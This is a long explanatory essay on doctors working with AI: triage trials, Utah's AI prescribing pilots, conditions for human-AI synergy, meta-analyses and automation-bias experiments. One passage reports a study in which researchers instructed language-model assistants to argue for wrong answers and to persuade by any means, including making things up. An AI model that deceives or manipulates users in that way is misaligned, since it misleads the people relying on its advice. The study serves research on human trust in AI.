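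Supporters of dividing the work and supporters of assistance can both cite MASAI. Rajpurkar and Topol use it as their example of case allocation, because the AI decided how many radiologists would read each scan. Supporters of assistance can reply that a radiologist read every scan. For the riskier scans, radiologists looked for themselves before the AI showed them what they might have missed, much as in a critiquing system.

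Allocation probably reduced the work, but it is unlikely to explain the extra cancers found. Lång and colleagues cite an analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 people than single reading, so removing the second reader from nine scans in ten should have caused a few cancers to be missed. The scores and marks, which are a form of assistance, presumably more than made up for that loss. The trial cannot confirm this, because the women in the AI group got both allocation and assistance.

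MASAI also did not test whether the remaining radiologist was necessary. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* found that the version used in MASAI gave its top score to 87.1% of cancers found at screening. About one in eight therefore scored lower, in the range where MASAI used a single reader, and would have been missed if the AI had cleared all scans in that range without a radiologist. A newer version gave its top score to 93.5%, which would reduce the share missed to about one in 15.

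### When AI does as well alone

That comparison may slightly understate the AI's performance, because it leaves out cancers that radiologists missed and the AI might have caught. ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish trial, had radiologists and an AI read the same mammograms to compare different combinations of readers. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, the AI alone found 0.98 times as many cancers as two radiologists, which met the trial's test for being no worse. The AI with one radiologist found 1.04 times as many. If both figures are accurate, adding a radiologist to read every scan caught about six more cancers for every 100 the AI found alone.

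In diagnosis from written cases, doctors using AI have sometimes scored lower than the AI alone. Sánchez describes a 2024 trial in which doctors scored 74% with conventional resources and 76% with access to GPT-4, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The gap between doctors using the model and the model alone had nearly closed in the 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, which used a version set up to collaborate with doctors. But an advocate of delegation could still question whether the hospital gained anything by paying for the doctor's time.

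Some arithmetic shows how an expert can make an accurate program worse. Suppose an AI is right in 950 of 1,000 cases. A doctor reviews them all and overrules half of its 50 wrong answers, replacing each with the right one. She also overrules just 3% of its right answers. She fixes 25 mistakes and introduces about 29. In general, her review improves accuracy only if:

share of wrong answers she corrects ÷ share of right answers she spoils > a ÷ (1 − a)

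If an AI is 95% accurate, a human reviewer improves overall accuracy only if she is more than 19 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. At 75% accuracy, the threshold is three times. As AI improves, reviewers therefore have to become more discerning to avoid lowering accuracy. But this calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious, and a doctor who catches the few deadly ones may be worth having even if she lowers overall accuracy.

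The written cases also favour the AI more than a clinic would, because someone has already examined the patient, decided which findings matter and written them down. For example, when a case mentions a new heart murmur, the AI starts with a finding that a doctor would have to detect in a clinic.

Experiments can underrate experts, too. *ESR Essentials*, guidance from the European Society of Breast Imaging, describes an AI that outperformed 61% of 101 radiologists who read mammograms for research studies. But AI performed only about as well as radiologists had in real screening programmes. Radiologists in an experiment know that no patient depends on them, and they may lack the earlier scans they would normally consult.

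AI has already passed a trial in which it made one narrow medical decision on its own. Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, so people with the disease need regular eye checks. Sánchez describes a study of 900 people with diabetes in which an AI judged whether they had this damage, with no specialist reviewing its answers. It detected 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of people without the damage, which met the targets agreed in advance with the US regulator, the FDA.

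### Patients who would otherwise see nobody

In all these studies, the alternative to AI is an expert, but for many patients it is a long wait or no care at all. The Utah Department of Commerce says up to 500,000 of the state's residents lack adequate access to behavioural health care. For them, an AI somewhat worse than a good doctor could still be a large improvement, and requiring a doctor to approve everything it does would again limit care to what the available doctors can handle.

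In a test in Utah, adults have been able since October 2026 to get a first prescription for acne from an AI made by Nolla Health, without visiting a doctor. According to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), the patient answers a questionnaire and scans their face from five angles with a phone, and the app produces a treatment plan within about 15 minutes. The service costs from $4.99 a month. The AI can prescribe only creams and other treatments applied to the skin, all from an approved list, and it does not treat severe acne.

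Doctors check less of its work at each stage.

| Stage | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two doctors approve every prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | One doctor reviews every case afterwards |
| 3 | The rest | One doctor reviews a sample, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation |

ABC News, citing the company, says the stage-three sample is 10% of prescriptions each month, while ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) says doctors will review a sample every week. To move up a stage, the company needs written approval from the state, 95% agreement between the AI and doctors, and no serious harm to any patient.

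These targets are less demanding than they sound. Before the pilot began, the company reported that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations. In the first stage, doctors see the AI's prescription before deciding whether to approve it, so some of their agreement may be automation bias. It would be a better test if they prescribed before seeing the AI's choice. And if none of the first 100 patients suffers serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. After 500 patients without serious harm, it could still be as high as 0.6%. That is probably good enough for acne cream, where serious harm is rare, but it would be weak evidence of safety for a heart drug.

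Utah started with renewals of existing prescriptions, authorising the company Doctronic in January 2026 to use AI to renew drugs for chronic conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure. A doctor must check the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs before the AI can renew that class alone, according to *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, an analysis by the law firm Dinsmore. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that in April the state's medical licensing board strongly recommended suspending the pilot. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing (2026) defended the safeguards and said it looked forward to involving the board more in oversight. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a practitioner was still authorising every request, and the state had not yet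 measured the benefit.

So neither pilot has shown that AI prescribing reaches people who would otherwise go without. Adults with mild acne who download an app may already have access to a doctor. If most of them do, that pilot will mainly show whether the AI is cheaper and safe enough.

### What still needs a person

A program that works alone has only the information someone gives it. A critic of AI renewals told Drug Topics (2026), a pharmacy magazine, that Doctronic's system cannot measure the blood pressure of a patient who asks for more lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug, whereas a pharmacist can. Similarly, an AI could ask the man with three weeks of fever every sensible question and still miss his heart murmur, because someone has to listen to his chest to detect it. The AI might order blood cultures anyway because of the fever. But a nurse with a stethoscope could also tell it about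 the murmur, so it would not need a doctor for that step.

Some duties are harder to hand over because the law reserves them for people. In Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program*, Zach Boyd, who directs Utah's AI policy office, said that most practitioners regard the boundaries between medical roles as "kind of sacred" and that the law has to define them. His office can waive some state rules, but not federal ones. Law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that the acne pilot raises the question of whether the app is a medical device that needs FDA permission, and whether federal law allows an AI to prescribe at all.

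Patients also need someone to answer for mistakes, and Utah holds the company responsible. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's contract for the acne pilot, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), bars Nolla Health from using its terms of service to limit its liability for harm that the AI causes. A claim against the company may serve an injured patient better than suing a doctor who approved hundreds of AI prescriptions in a day, but it doesn't give the patient a person who can explain what went wrong.

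### Unusual cases and repeated mistakes

Humans and AI tend to fail on different cases, which is a good reason to keep both. The Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz gave Knowable Magazine the example of an imaginary AI that finds 95% of the nodules in lung scans, while radiologists find 90%. Replacing the radiologists would be a mistake, he said, because they would spot some of the 5% the AI missed.

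This is consistent with the arithmetic of overruling, because a radiologist who looks for nodules separately can add to the AI's findings without rejecting any of them. The AI misses five nodules in every 100. If her misses were unrelated to the AI's, she would find 90% of those five, and together they would miss fewer than one in 100. In practice, the faintest nodules are hard for both, so she would find fewer. She would also add her own false alarms to the AI's. A second opinion is most valuable when the AI and the expert make different mistakes and when a missed finding is much worse than an unnecessary test, as it often is in cancer screening.

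AI mistakes can also affect many more people than one doctor's, because a program that misjudges one kind of rash harms patients everywhere it is used. Sampling may not reveal the fault quickly. If a program writes 1,000 prescriptions in a month and five are wrong, a random 10% sample will miss all five about 59% of the time. The Utah pilot partly guards against this by having a doctor look at every side effect, but a drug that fails to work may not cause one.

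Keeping an expert involved is not a reliable remedy either. Sánchez cites an outside test of a sepsis model that was already in clinical use. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, the model ranked the one with sepsis higher only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Clinicians had been receiving the model's output, but routine use did not reveal the problem. Someone had to compare its predictions with the outcomes of a large number of patients. Such tests are needed whether an AI advises or decides, but more so when it decides. Once a test reveals a fault, correcting one program is easier than retraining thousands of doctors.

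### Teammates instead of AI doctors

*Beyond autonomy* (2026), a commentary from a radiology laboratory at Northwestern University, takes the opposing view that medicine needs AI teammates, which gather information, spot patterns and write notes while clinicians supply context, ethical judgment and accountability. Its most persuasive examples are assistants that take over paperwork. In one study, clinicians who used a program that listens to consultations and drafts the notes spent 43% less time on documentation.

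The commentary's evidence against autonomy is weaker. It cites Google's AMIE, which outperformed primary care doctors on 30 of 32 measures of diagnostic conversation but could not order tests or prescribe because it lacked permission. Utah has since let another company's AI prescribe. The commentary also describes a Stanford experiment in which researchers combined the best AI agent for each step of a diagnosis. That combination was right 67.7% of the time, compared with 77.4% for a system of individually weaker agents that worked together better. This is a useful warning about dividing a task into steps, because information can get lost between them. But both systems consisted entirely of AI, so the experiment did not test whether adding a doctor would have helped.

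The commentary also cites a study in which AI support cut the accuracy of high-performing clinicians by almost 50%, because they deferred to the AI even when their first judgment was correct. Rajpurkar and Topol use similar results to argue that experts and AI should work separately.

The two sides partly agree. Rajpurkar and Topol do not support complete automation, and *Beyond autonomy* accepts that AI can handle simple, low-risk decisions made in large numbers. Its example is ChestLink, which has European approval to report normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. ChestLink detects 99.9% of abnormal scans and can clear about 36% of normal ones. Letting it clear scans is low-risk only because it misses so few abnormal ones, since no radiologist will check the one in 1,000 abnormal scans that it clears by mistake. The two sides disagree about which other decisions are safe enough to automate.

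## When an expert and an AI together do better than either alone

Suppose doctors get 80% of cases right on their own and 85% right with help from an AI that would get 90% right by itself. Supporters of assistance can call this a success because the AI helped the doctors, while supporters of delegation can reply that the hospital would have done better using the AI alone.

The two are applying different tests. Augmentation means that the human with AI does better than the human alone. Synergy means that the human with AI does better than both the human alone and the AI alone. Let X be the truth about a case, H the human's own answer, A the AI's answer and F the final decision. In symbols:

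augmentation: P(F = X) > P(H = X)

synergy: P(F = X) > P(H = X) and P(F = X) > P(A = X)

The doctors in the example achieve augmentation but not synergy. Augmentation is the fairer test when law or ethics rule out letting the AI decide, because the only alternative is the human working alone. When the AI could decide, a hospital that does not achieve synergy would get more cases right by using just the doctor or just the AI.

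### How disagreements decide the result

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) works out what synergy requires. It considers yes-or-no judgments, such as whether an X-ray shows a fracture. The expert and the AI each give an answer, and then someone, usually the expert, makes the final decision. Each of the three can be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. Each combination is written as three digits, for the expert, the AI and the final decision in that order, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. For example, 101 means that only the AI was wrong.

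Suppose an AI gets 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases right, a doctor gets 800 right, and their errors are unrelated. Both are right in 720 cases, only the AI in 180, only the doctor in 80, and neither in 20. When they agree, the doctor keeps the shared answer, so the AI can change her result only in the 260 cases where they disagree. She accepts the AI's answer in 171 of the 180 cases where it is right and overrules it in 40 of the 80 where it is wrong. That gives her 931 correct answers, more than she or the AI gets alone. A colleague who is just as accurate on his own also overrules 40 of the AI's wrong answers but accepts only 126 of its right ones, so he gets 886 correct, fewer than the AI alone.

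| Code | What happened | Doctor | Colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | Both were right, and the answer stood | 720 | 720 |
| 110 | Both were right, but the final decision was wrong | 0 | 0 |
| 101 | The expert rightly overruled the AI | 40 | 40 |
| 100 | The expert gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one | 40 | 40 |
| 011 | The expert accepted the AI's correction | 171 | 126 |
| 010 | The expert wrongly overruled the AI | 9 | 54 |
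| 001 | Both were wrong, but the final decision was right | 0 | 0 |
| 000 | All three were wrong | 20 | 20 |
| | **Final decisions that were right** | **931** | **886** |

Each doctor's score is the AI's 900, plus the cases where they were right to overrule it, minus those where they were wrong to do so. The doctor scores 900 + 40 − 9 = 931, and her colleague scores 900 + 40 − 54 = 886. Both beat the 800 they would have scored alone, but only the doctor beats the AI.

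Campagner and colleagues call it human correction when an expert who overrules the AI is right more often than wrong, and algorithmic correction when the AI is right more often than wrong in cases where the expert gives way to it.

human correction: P(101) > P(010)

algorithmic correction: P(011) > P(100)

They proved that if the expert always keeps an answer she and the AI agree on, synergy occurs exactly when both conditions hold. When the two disagree, she must mostly side with whoever is right. The colleague fails the first condition by 40 to 54 but meets the second by 126 to 40. If the AI is more accurate than the expert, human correction is enough, because anyone more accurate than the AI is also more accurate than the expert.

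People do sometimes abandon an answer that they and the AI share. The general condition for synergy allows for this:

P(101) − P(010) > P(110) − P(001)

P(011) − P(100) > P(110) − P(001)

The right-hand side is the net harm from abandoning shared answers, and the gains from settling disagreements have to exceed it.

A hospital can use these conditions to find where its doctors get cases wrong, but not to work out how to make them better at settling disagreements with the AI. The conditions also show that synergy doesn't require especially good judgment about advice. The doctor in the example followed half of the AI's wrong suggestions when her own answer was right, and she still got 31 more cases right than the AI.

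### Why a stronger AI is harder to improve on

A more accurate AI leaves the doctor fewer mistakes to correct and more correct suggestions that she could wrongly override. If the hospital bought an AI that got 980 of the 1,000 cases right, and its errors were still unrelated to hers, the doctor would be right and the AI wrong in only 16 cases, down from 80.

When an AI disagrees with an expert, her confidence becomes a poorer guide to whether she is right, and more so the more accurate the AI is. Suppose that when a doctor feels 95% sure of a diagnosis, she is right 95% of the time. If the AI is right in 90% of those cases and its errors are unrelated to hers, she will be right in 68% of the cases where they disagree. If the AI is right in 98% of them, she will be right in only 28% of the disagreements, so she should usually defer to it even though she feels almost certain.

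*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that no rule based only on stated confidence can combine a person's and a program's answers well in every situation. The proof assumes that both are calibrated, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Unless a rule almost always follows the same party, it does worse in some situations than the less accurate of the two. This applies to rules such as averaging their probabilities or following whoever is more confident.

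The theorem allows one exception. Following a calibrated party is always safe if that party is completely certain, but even 99% confidence is not enough. Peng and colleagues suggest that one party could therefore make the decisions while the other steps in only to correct obvious mistakes.

The theorem concerns guarantees, so a rule that fails in some conceivable situation might still work well in most hospitals. A doctor can also look at the patient, which gives her more information than the two probabilities. Peng and colleagues point out that successful methods of combining predictions usually benefit from either independent errors or data on who tends to be right when the parties disagree.

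Independent errors are hard to arrange. Suppose the first AI still gets 900 cases right and the doctor 800, but they find the same cases difficult, so the doctor is right on only 20 of the 100 cases the AI gets wrong, instead of 80. Even if they settled every disagreement correctly, they would get 920 cases right, compared with 980 when their errors were unrelated. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) gives the example of two radiologists who trained at the same institution and share the same diagnostic habits. If their errors overlap too much, no method of choosing between them by confidence will improve on either one. The more accurate both are, the less their errors can overlap before this happens.

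*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), another mathematical analysis, concludes that a human and an AI can do better together than either alone only if the AI's ability falls within a certain range. When the two rely on much the same information, a weak AI does more harm through misuse than it does good, and a very strong AI is better left to decide alone. The range narrows as their information overlaps more.

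People may also fail to notice that the AI's prediction relies on some of the same evidence as their own judgment. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading. A radiologist who makes this mistake counts the same shadow on a scan twice, once in her own reading and again in the AI's prediction.

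### Seven groups of clinicians

Campagner and colleagues applied their conditions to seven existing medical datasets. In every study, clinicians gave their own answer, saw the AI's, and then made a final decision. The last two columns of the table show how many times clinicians rightly and wrongly overruled the AI.

| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Together | Rightly overruled | Wrongly overruled |
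|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee injuries on MRI scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 | 238 |
| Heart traces (ECGs) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 | 102 |
| Risk of bleeding in the gut | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 | 649 |
| Inflammation of the small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 | 350 |
| Spinal fractures on X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 | 9 |
| Activity of ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 | 345 |
| Growths in the bowel | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 | 251 |

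All seven groups achieved augmentation, but only the last three achieved synergy. In those three, the clinicians on their own were at least slightly more accurate than the AI. In the other four, the AI was more accurate, and the clinicians overruled it wrongly more often than rightly. The largest gain, nine points on spinal X-rays, came from just seven orthopaedic surgeons looking at 12 images, so it may not hold up in a larger study.

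Campagner and colleagues describe the four failures as a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. Margondai and colleagues cite an experiment that found a similar effect. Recruiters with a high-quality AI read job applications less carefully, and made worse choices, than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one.

The clinical data suggest that the main problem in the four failures was underreliance on the AI, rather than overreliance. When clinicians' first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, they kept the wrong answer 59% to 84% of the time. They seldom deferred to the AI when it was wrong, since those whose first answer was right kept it 85% to 91% of the time.

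The studies of bleeding and ulcerative colitis both drew on the same group of 274 medical professionals and used a simulated AI. When participants were wrong and the AI was right, they rejected its suggestion 63% of the time in the bleeding study and 66% in the colitis study. When they were right and it was wrong, they kept their answer 85% and 78% of the time. They handled the advice slightly better in the bleeding study, yet only in the colitis study did clinicians and AI together do better than either alone. The AI was right in 68% of the disagreements about bleeding and 45% of those about colitis. Participants behaved much the same way in both studies, but the results differed because the AI was more accurate than the clinicians on bleeding and less accurate on colitis.

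These results complicate the case for having experts answer first. Committing to an answer may have helped the clinicians resist bad advice, but it may also have made them reluctant to accept good advice. The data don't show whether either effect occurred, because no group saw the AI's answer first. The researchers also simulated the AI in all four failures, and its mistakes may lack the clues that help experts recognise a real AI's mistakes.

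### What hundreds of experiments found

Seven datasets are too few to show how often synergy occurs. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured the performance of humans alone, AI alone and the two together. Many tested several designs or outcomes, which gave 370 results in all.

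Some experiments measured accuracy and others measured speed or quality, so the researchers converted each result to a common scale called Hedges' g. Leaving aside a small correction for small samples, it is:

g = (average score together − average score of the baseline) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores vary. If the standard deviation on a test is ten points, a g of 0.5 means a gain of five points. The baseline for augmentation is the human alone, while the baseline for synergy is whichever of the human or the AI scored better on average in that experiment.

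On average, humans working with AI did better than humans working alone (g = 0.64). But they did worse than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

The average combines opposite results. When humans were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments, people judged hotel reviews and photographs of birds with help from an AI that was right 73% of the time on both tasks. On their own, they spotted fake reviews only 55% of the time, and the AI's help raised this to 69%, which was still worse than the AI alone. They identified 81% of the birds on their own and 90% with the AI.

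Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust advice about it. This may be true, but some of the difference would appear even without this skill. Someone who ignored the AI would score zero on this measure if she were better than the AI, and below zero if she were worse.

The kind of task also mattered. When people chose from a fixed set of options, the combination did worse than the better party alone (g = −0.27). When they created something, such as a text or an image, it did better (g = 0.19). With only 34 results, that gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Diagnosis is a choice among options, so these findings are discouraging for a doctor deciding whether her patient has endocarditis, but more encouraging for the parts of her job that involve writing.

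Most of these experiments tested older systems that sorted images or predicted outcomes, and Margondai and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to newer ones. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since addressed this in *AutoAnalysis* with a second analysis that covers only generative AI, which produces text or images. As of October 2026, it included 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the first analysis.

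| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with humans alone | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Compared with the better of human and AI | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Results behind the second comparison | 370 | 171 |

The pattern is the same, although the AI is very different. But the second comparison now depends on just 54 experiments, because most researchers did not test the AI alone. When Vaccaro and colleagues removed eight experiments with unusual results, the loss shrank from −0.35 to −0.20 but remained statistically significant. The confidence intervals of the two analyses overlap, so we can't conclude that combinations have got worse.

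The gain over humans alone may be overestimated. Smaller experiments reported larger gains, which can happen when researchers publish small studies only if they find a benefit. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), a preliminary version of the first analysis, reported signs of the same problem.

The second analysis also found that people improved more when the AI explained its answers, and that combinations did better on both measures when the human and the AI handled different parts of the task. The first analysis had found no significant effect of either. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the new findings as ideas to test in future experiments, because they made many comparisons and because studies that differ in one way tend to differ in others.

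AI agents did most of the work for the second analysis, including finding papers, reading them and extracting the figures. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage. They also had an agent built on a different company's model check samples of the work. It agreed with 90% of the initial decisions about which papers to consider and 83% of the final decisions about which to include. It found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes in the 30 papers whose figures it checked. These samples are small, but the overall result is similar to that of the first analysis, so errors by the agents are unlikely to explain it.

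A bigger limitation is how much the experiments differ. Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that about 94% of the variation in the synergy results reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance, so the average of −0.35 is a poor predictor of the result in any particular hospital or court. The analysis also includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take months or years to appear, so many of the experiments probably tested models weaker than those available in late 2026. If newer models are further ahead of the people who use them, synergy should be harder to achieve on the same tasks.

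### Learning when the AI is wrong

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) think the first analysis made collaboration look worse than it is. They reexamined its 74 papers and found that the typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice. Only ten papers included a condition in which participants saw the correct answer after each case. Without that feedback, people had little chance to learn when to trust the AI over their own judgment.

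| | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All results | −0.17 | 0.12 |
| Results where the AI explained its answers | −0.31 | 0.30 |

The figures are values of g, comparing the human and AI together with the better of the two alone. The contrast between experiments with and without feedback is clearest where the AI gave explanations, perhaps because feedback let people learn which explanations to believe. A lack of feedback might be partly why explanations had disappointing results in earlier experiments. But only 24 results combined explanations with feedback, and their average effect could still be zero. None of the experiments varied feedback deliberately, so those that provided it may have done better for other reasons. Berger and colleagues acknowledge this and call for direct tests.

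Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran such tests in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, although they measured trust, not synergy. Participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with a language-model assistant. The researchers instructed some assistants to argue for the right answer in the first four conversations and others to argue for the wrong one, then checked whether participants accepted the assistant's answer in the fifth.

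When participants had learned the correct answer after each conversation, they accepted advice from consistently right assistants 67% of the time and from consistently wrong ones 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so participants were no more likely to follow an assistant with a good record. Most had trusted the assistants from the start, and they became more sceptical only when feedback showed them the assistants' mistakes.

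Even feedback did not fully protect participants. In the last conversation of the first of the four experiments, an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row still persuaded 61% of them on a question they had been unsure of. The assistants had instructions to be as persuasive as possible, including by making things up, so ordinary decision support may be easier to resist. But most decision support is wrong far less often, which makes its mistakes harder to learn from.

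Jones and colleagues tested whether people can learn that an assistant is bad. To improve on a good AI, an expert has to learn which cases it gets wrong, and this takes much more experience. In a 30-case experiment, an AI that is right 90% of the time makes only about three mistakes. Even someone who is told about all three will struggle to see what they have in common.

Doctors often don't hear about an AI's mistakes. If the AI misses a fracture, the patient may return in pain a week later, but he may also go to another hospital. Even if he returns, it may be unclear whether the AI, the doctor or the quality of the X-ray was to blame. Feedback is better in some specialties. For example, a laboratory examines most growths that doctors remove from the bowel, so a hospital could routinely tell each doctor whether she or the AI had been right.

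Such records would also show who tends to be right when the doctor and the AI disagree, which Peng and colleagues consider necessary data. A hospital could use them to decide which kinds of disagreement the doctor should settle and which the AI should. Campagner and colleagues suggest training experts on examples of the AI's errors, which could show a doctor more of its mistakes in an afternoon than she would recognise in weeks of ordinary practice.

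## Whether experts notice when the AI is wrong

An expert can learn which cases an AI gets wrong only if she finds out about its mistakes, and she often has to spot them herself. Researchers test whether experts can do this by making some of an AI's advice wrong on purpose. They then compare experts' accuracy on those cases with their accuracy when the advice is correct or when they have no advice.

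### Wrong suggestions on X-rays

The mammogram study that Rajpurkar and Topol cite is a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, in which wrong suggestions cut accuracy from 82.3% to 45.5%. Sánchez also includes it in his review. Twenty-seven radiologists graded mammograms for signs of cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade, supposedly from an AI. The researchers had made up the suggestions, and 12 of the 40 were wrong.

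The figures that Rajpurkar and Topol cite are for the most experienced radiologists. The least experienced got about 80% of mammograms right when the AI's suggestion was right, almost the same as the most experienced, but only about 20% when it was wrong, which was far worse. A hospital whose AI was usually right would therefore have had trouble telling which radiologists depended on it.

Also in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 American clinicians cases of acute respiratory failure. The clinicians' accuracy fell 11.3 percentage points below their unaided level when they saw predictions from a systematically biased AI, Bihorac (2026) reports in *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis*. Highlighting the parts of the chest X-ray that the model had used did little to restore their accuracy. Clinicians still have to work out whether those parts support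 the diagnosis.

Jabbour's team also measured accuracy without advice, so they could show that wrong advice was worse than none. Several later experiments compare wrong advice only with right advice. The gap between the two includes the benefit of right advice, so these experiments can't measure how much harm the wrong advice did.

### Doctors trained to question AI

The medical students in the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues had heard only a brief warning about faulty alerts. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested doctors who were much better prepared. The 44 doctors, all in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to evaluate the models' answers. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o.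 Half had access to unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

In one case that Bihorac describes, a 55-year-old woman had drooping eyelids, trouble swallowing and weakness that grew worse during the day. Her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a treatable disease that disrupts the signals between nerves and muscles. The altered advice suggested ALS, a fatal disease of the nerve cells that control movement. It cited a test of the muscles' electrical activity, but a doctor who looked for the result would have found no such test in the case.

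Doctors given sound AI advice scored an average of 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given some flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. Their top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the second group's cases came with sound advice. If they did as well on those cases as the other group did, they must have averaged about 62% on the rest:

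(84.9 + 61.7) ÷ 2 = 73.3

About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to a summary by NEJM Clinician. Because the other doctors never saw the flawed advice, its effect on those who read it was probably larger than the overall result.

The trial can't show whether the course helped, since every doctor had taken it. It also had no group without AI, so doctors with flawed advice may have done no worse than they would have alone.

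### When patients' recoveries contradict the AI

Doctors can also discover an AI's mistakes by watching what happens to their patients. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether they do. Doctors recruited online treated 60 imaginary patients for an imaginary disease. An AI had supposedly labelled 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the doctor chose whether to give the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

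The patients' labels had no bearing on their recovery. In the first experiment, with 105 doctors, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 other doctors, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. At the end, doctors rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

| | Drug worked equally well for everyone | Drug was useless |
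|---|---|---|
| "Highly sensitive" patients given the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients given the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Rating for "highly sensitive" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rating for "low sensitivity" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the doctors' choices helped hide the AI's error. They gave the drug to more of the "highly sensitive" patients, so on average about 19 of those 30 recovered, compared with 14 of the others. A doctor who looked only at which group did better would have concluded that the labels were right. She could discover the mistake only by comparing the treated patients in each group, who recovered equally often.

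This can't fully explain the second experiment, because its two groups recovered equally often whatever the doctors did. But the doctors had seen about twice as many "highly sensitive" patients take the drug and recover, which may have made the drug look more effective for those patients.

The ratings may exaggerate how badly doctors misjudged the useless drug. Seventy per cent of patients who took it recovered, and some doctors may have reported roughly that figure instead of estimating how much difference the drug made. That misunderstanding would not explain why they rated the two groups differently.

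Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern in members of the public, so medical training apparently gave little protection. They accept that the doctors may have had good reason to defer. A doctor who has treated 60 patients should usually trust a classification tested on thousands, and nobody had told the participants that this one was untested. The doctors also knew nothing else about the disease or the patients. In a real clinic, a doctor might notice that a supposedly unsuitable patient resembled others who had done well on the drug.

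An AI can also become less accurate after a doctor has learned to trust it. Bihorac describes an experiment in which 48 physicians listened to recorded heart sounds while an AI grew steadily less reliable. Recording their own judgment first did not improve the physicians' overall accuracy.

### How much experience helps

Experienced doctors should find it easier to recognise bad advice because they know more. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) compared ten radiology trainees in their first three years with ten in their last two. All of them had completed a placement in breast imaging. The trainees read 15 invented cases, written as reports without images, and chose what to do next, such as a biopsy or a routine scan in a year.

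Each case came with an AI's estimate of the risk of cancer. The researchers wrote two versions of every case, one with a sound estimate and one with an estimate that differed from it by 33 to 80 percentage points. Each trainee saw only one version of a case, and about half the estimates they saw were wrong.

| Share of cases where trainees chose the right next step | Sound estimate | Wrong estimate |
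|---|---|---|
| Early trainees, all cases | 77% | 45% |
| Early trainees, cancers only | 92% | 48% |
| Advanced trainees, all cases | 91% | 89% |
| Advanced trainees, cancers only | 88% | 96% |

On a five-point scale, the early trainees typically rated their confidence in the wrong estimates at three, compared with four for the sound ones. They seem to have had doubts but lacked the knowledge to act on them. The advanced trainees typically rated their confidence in the wrong estimates at one.

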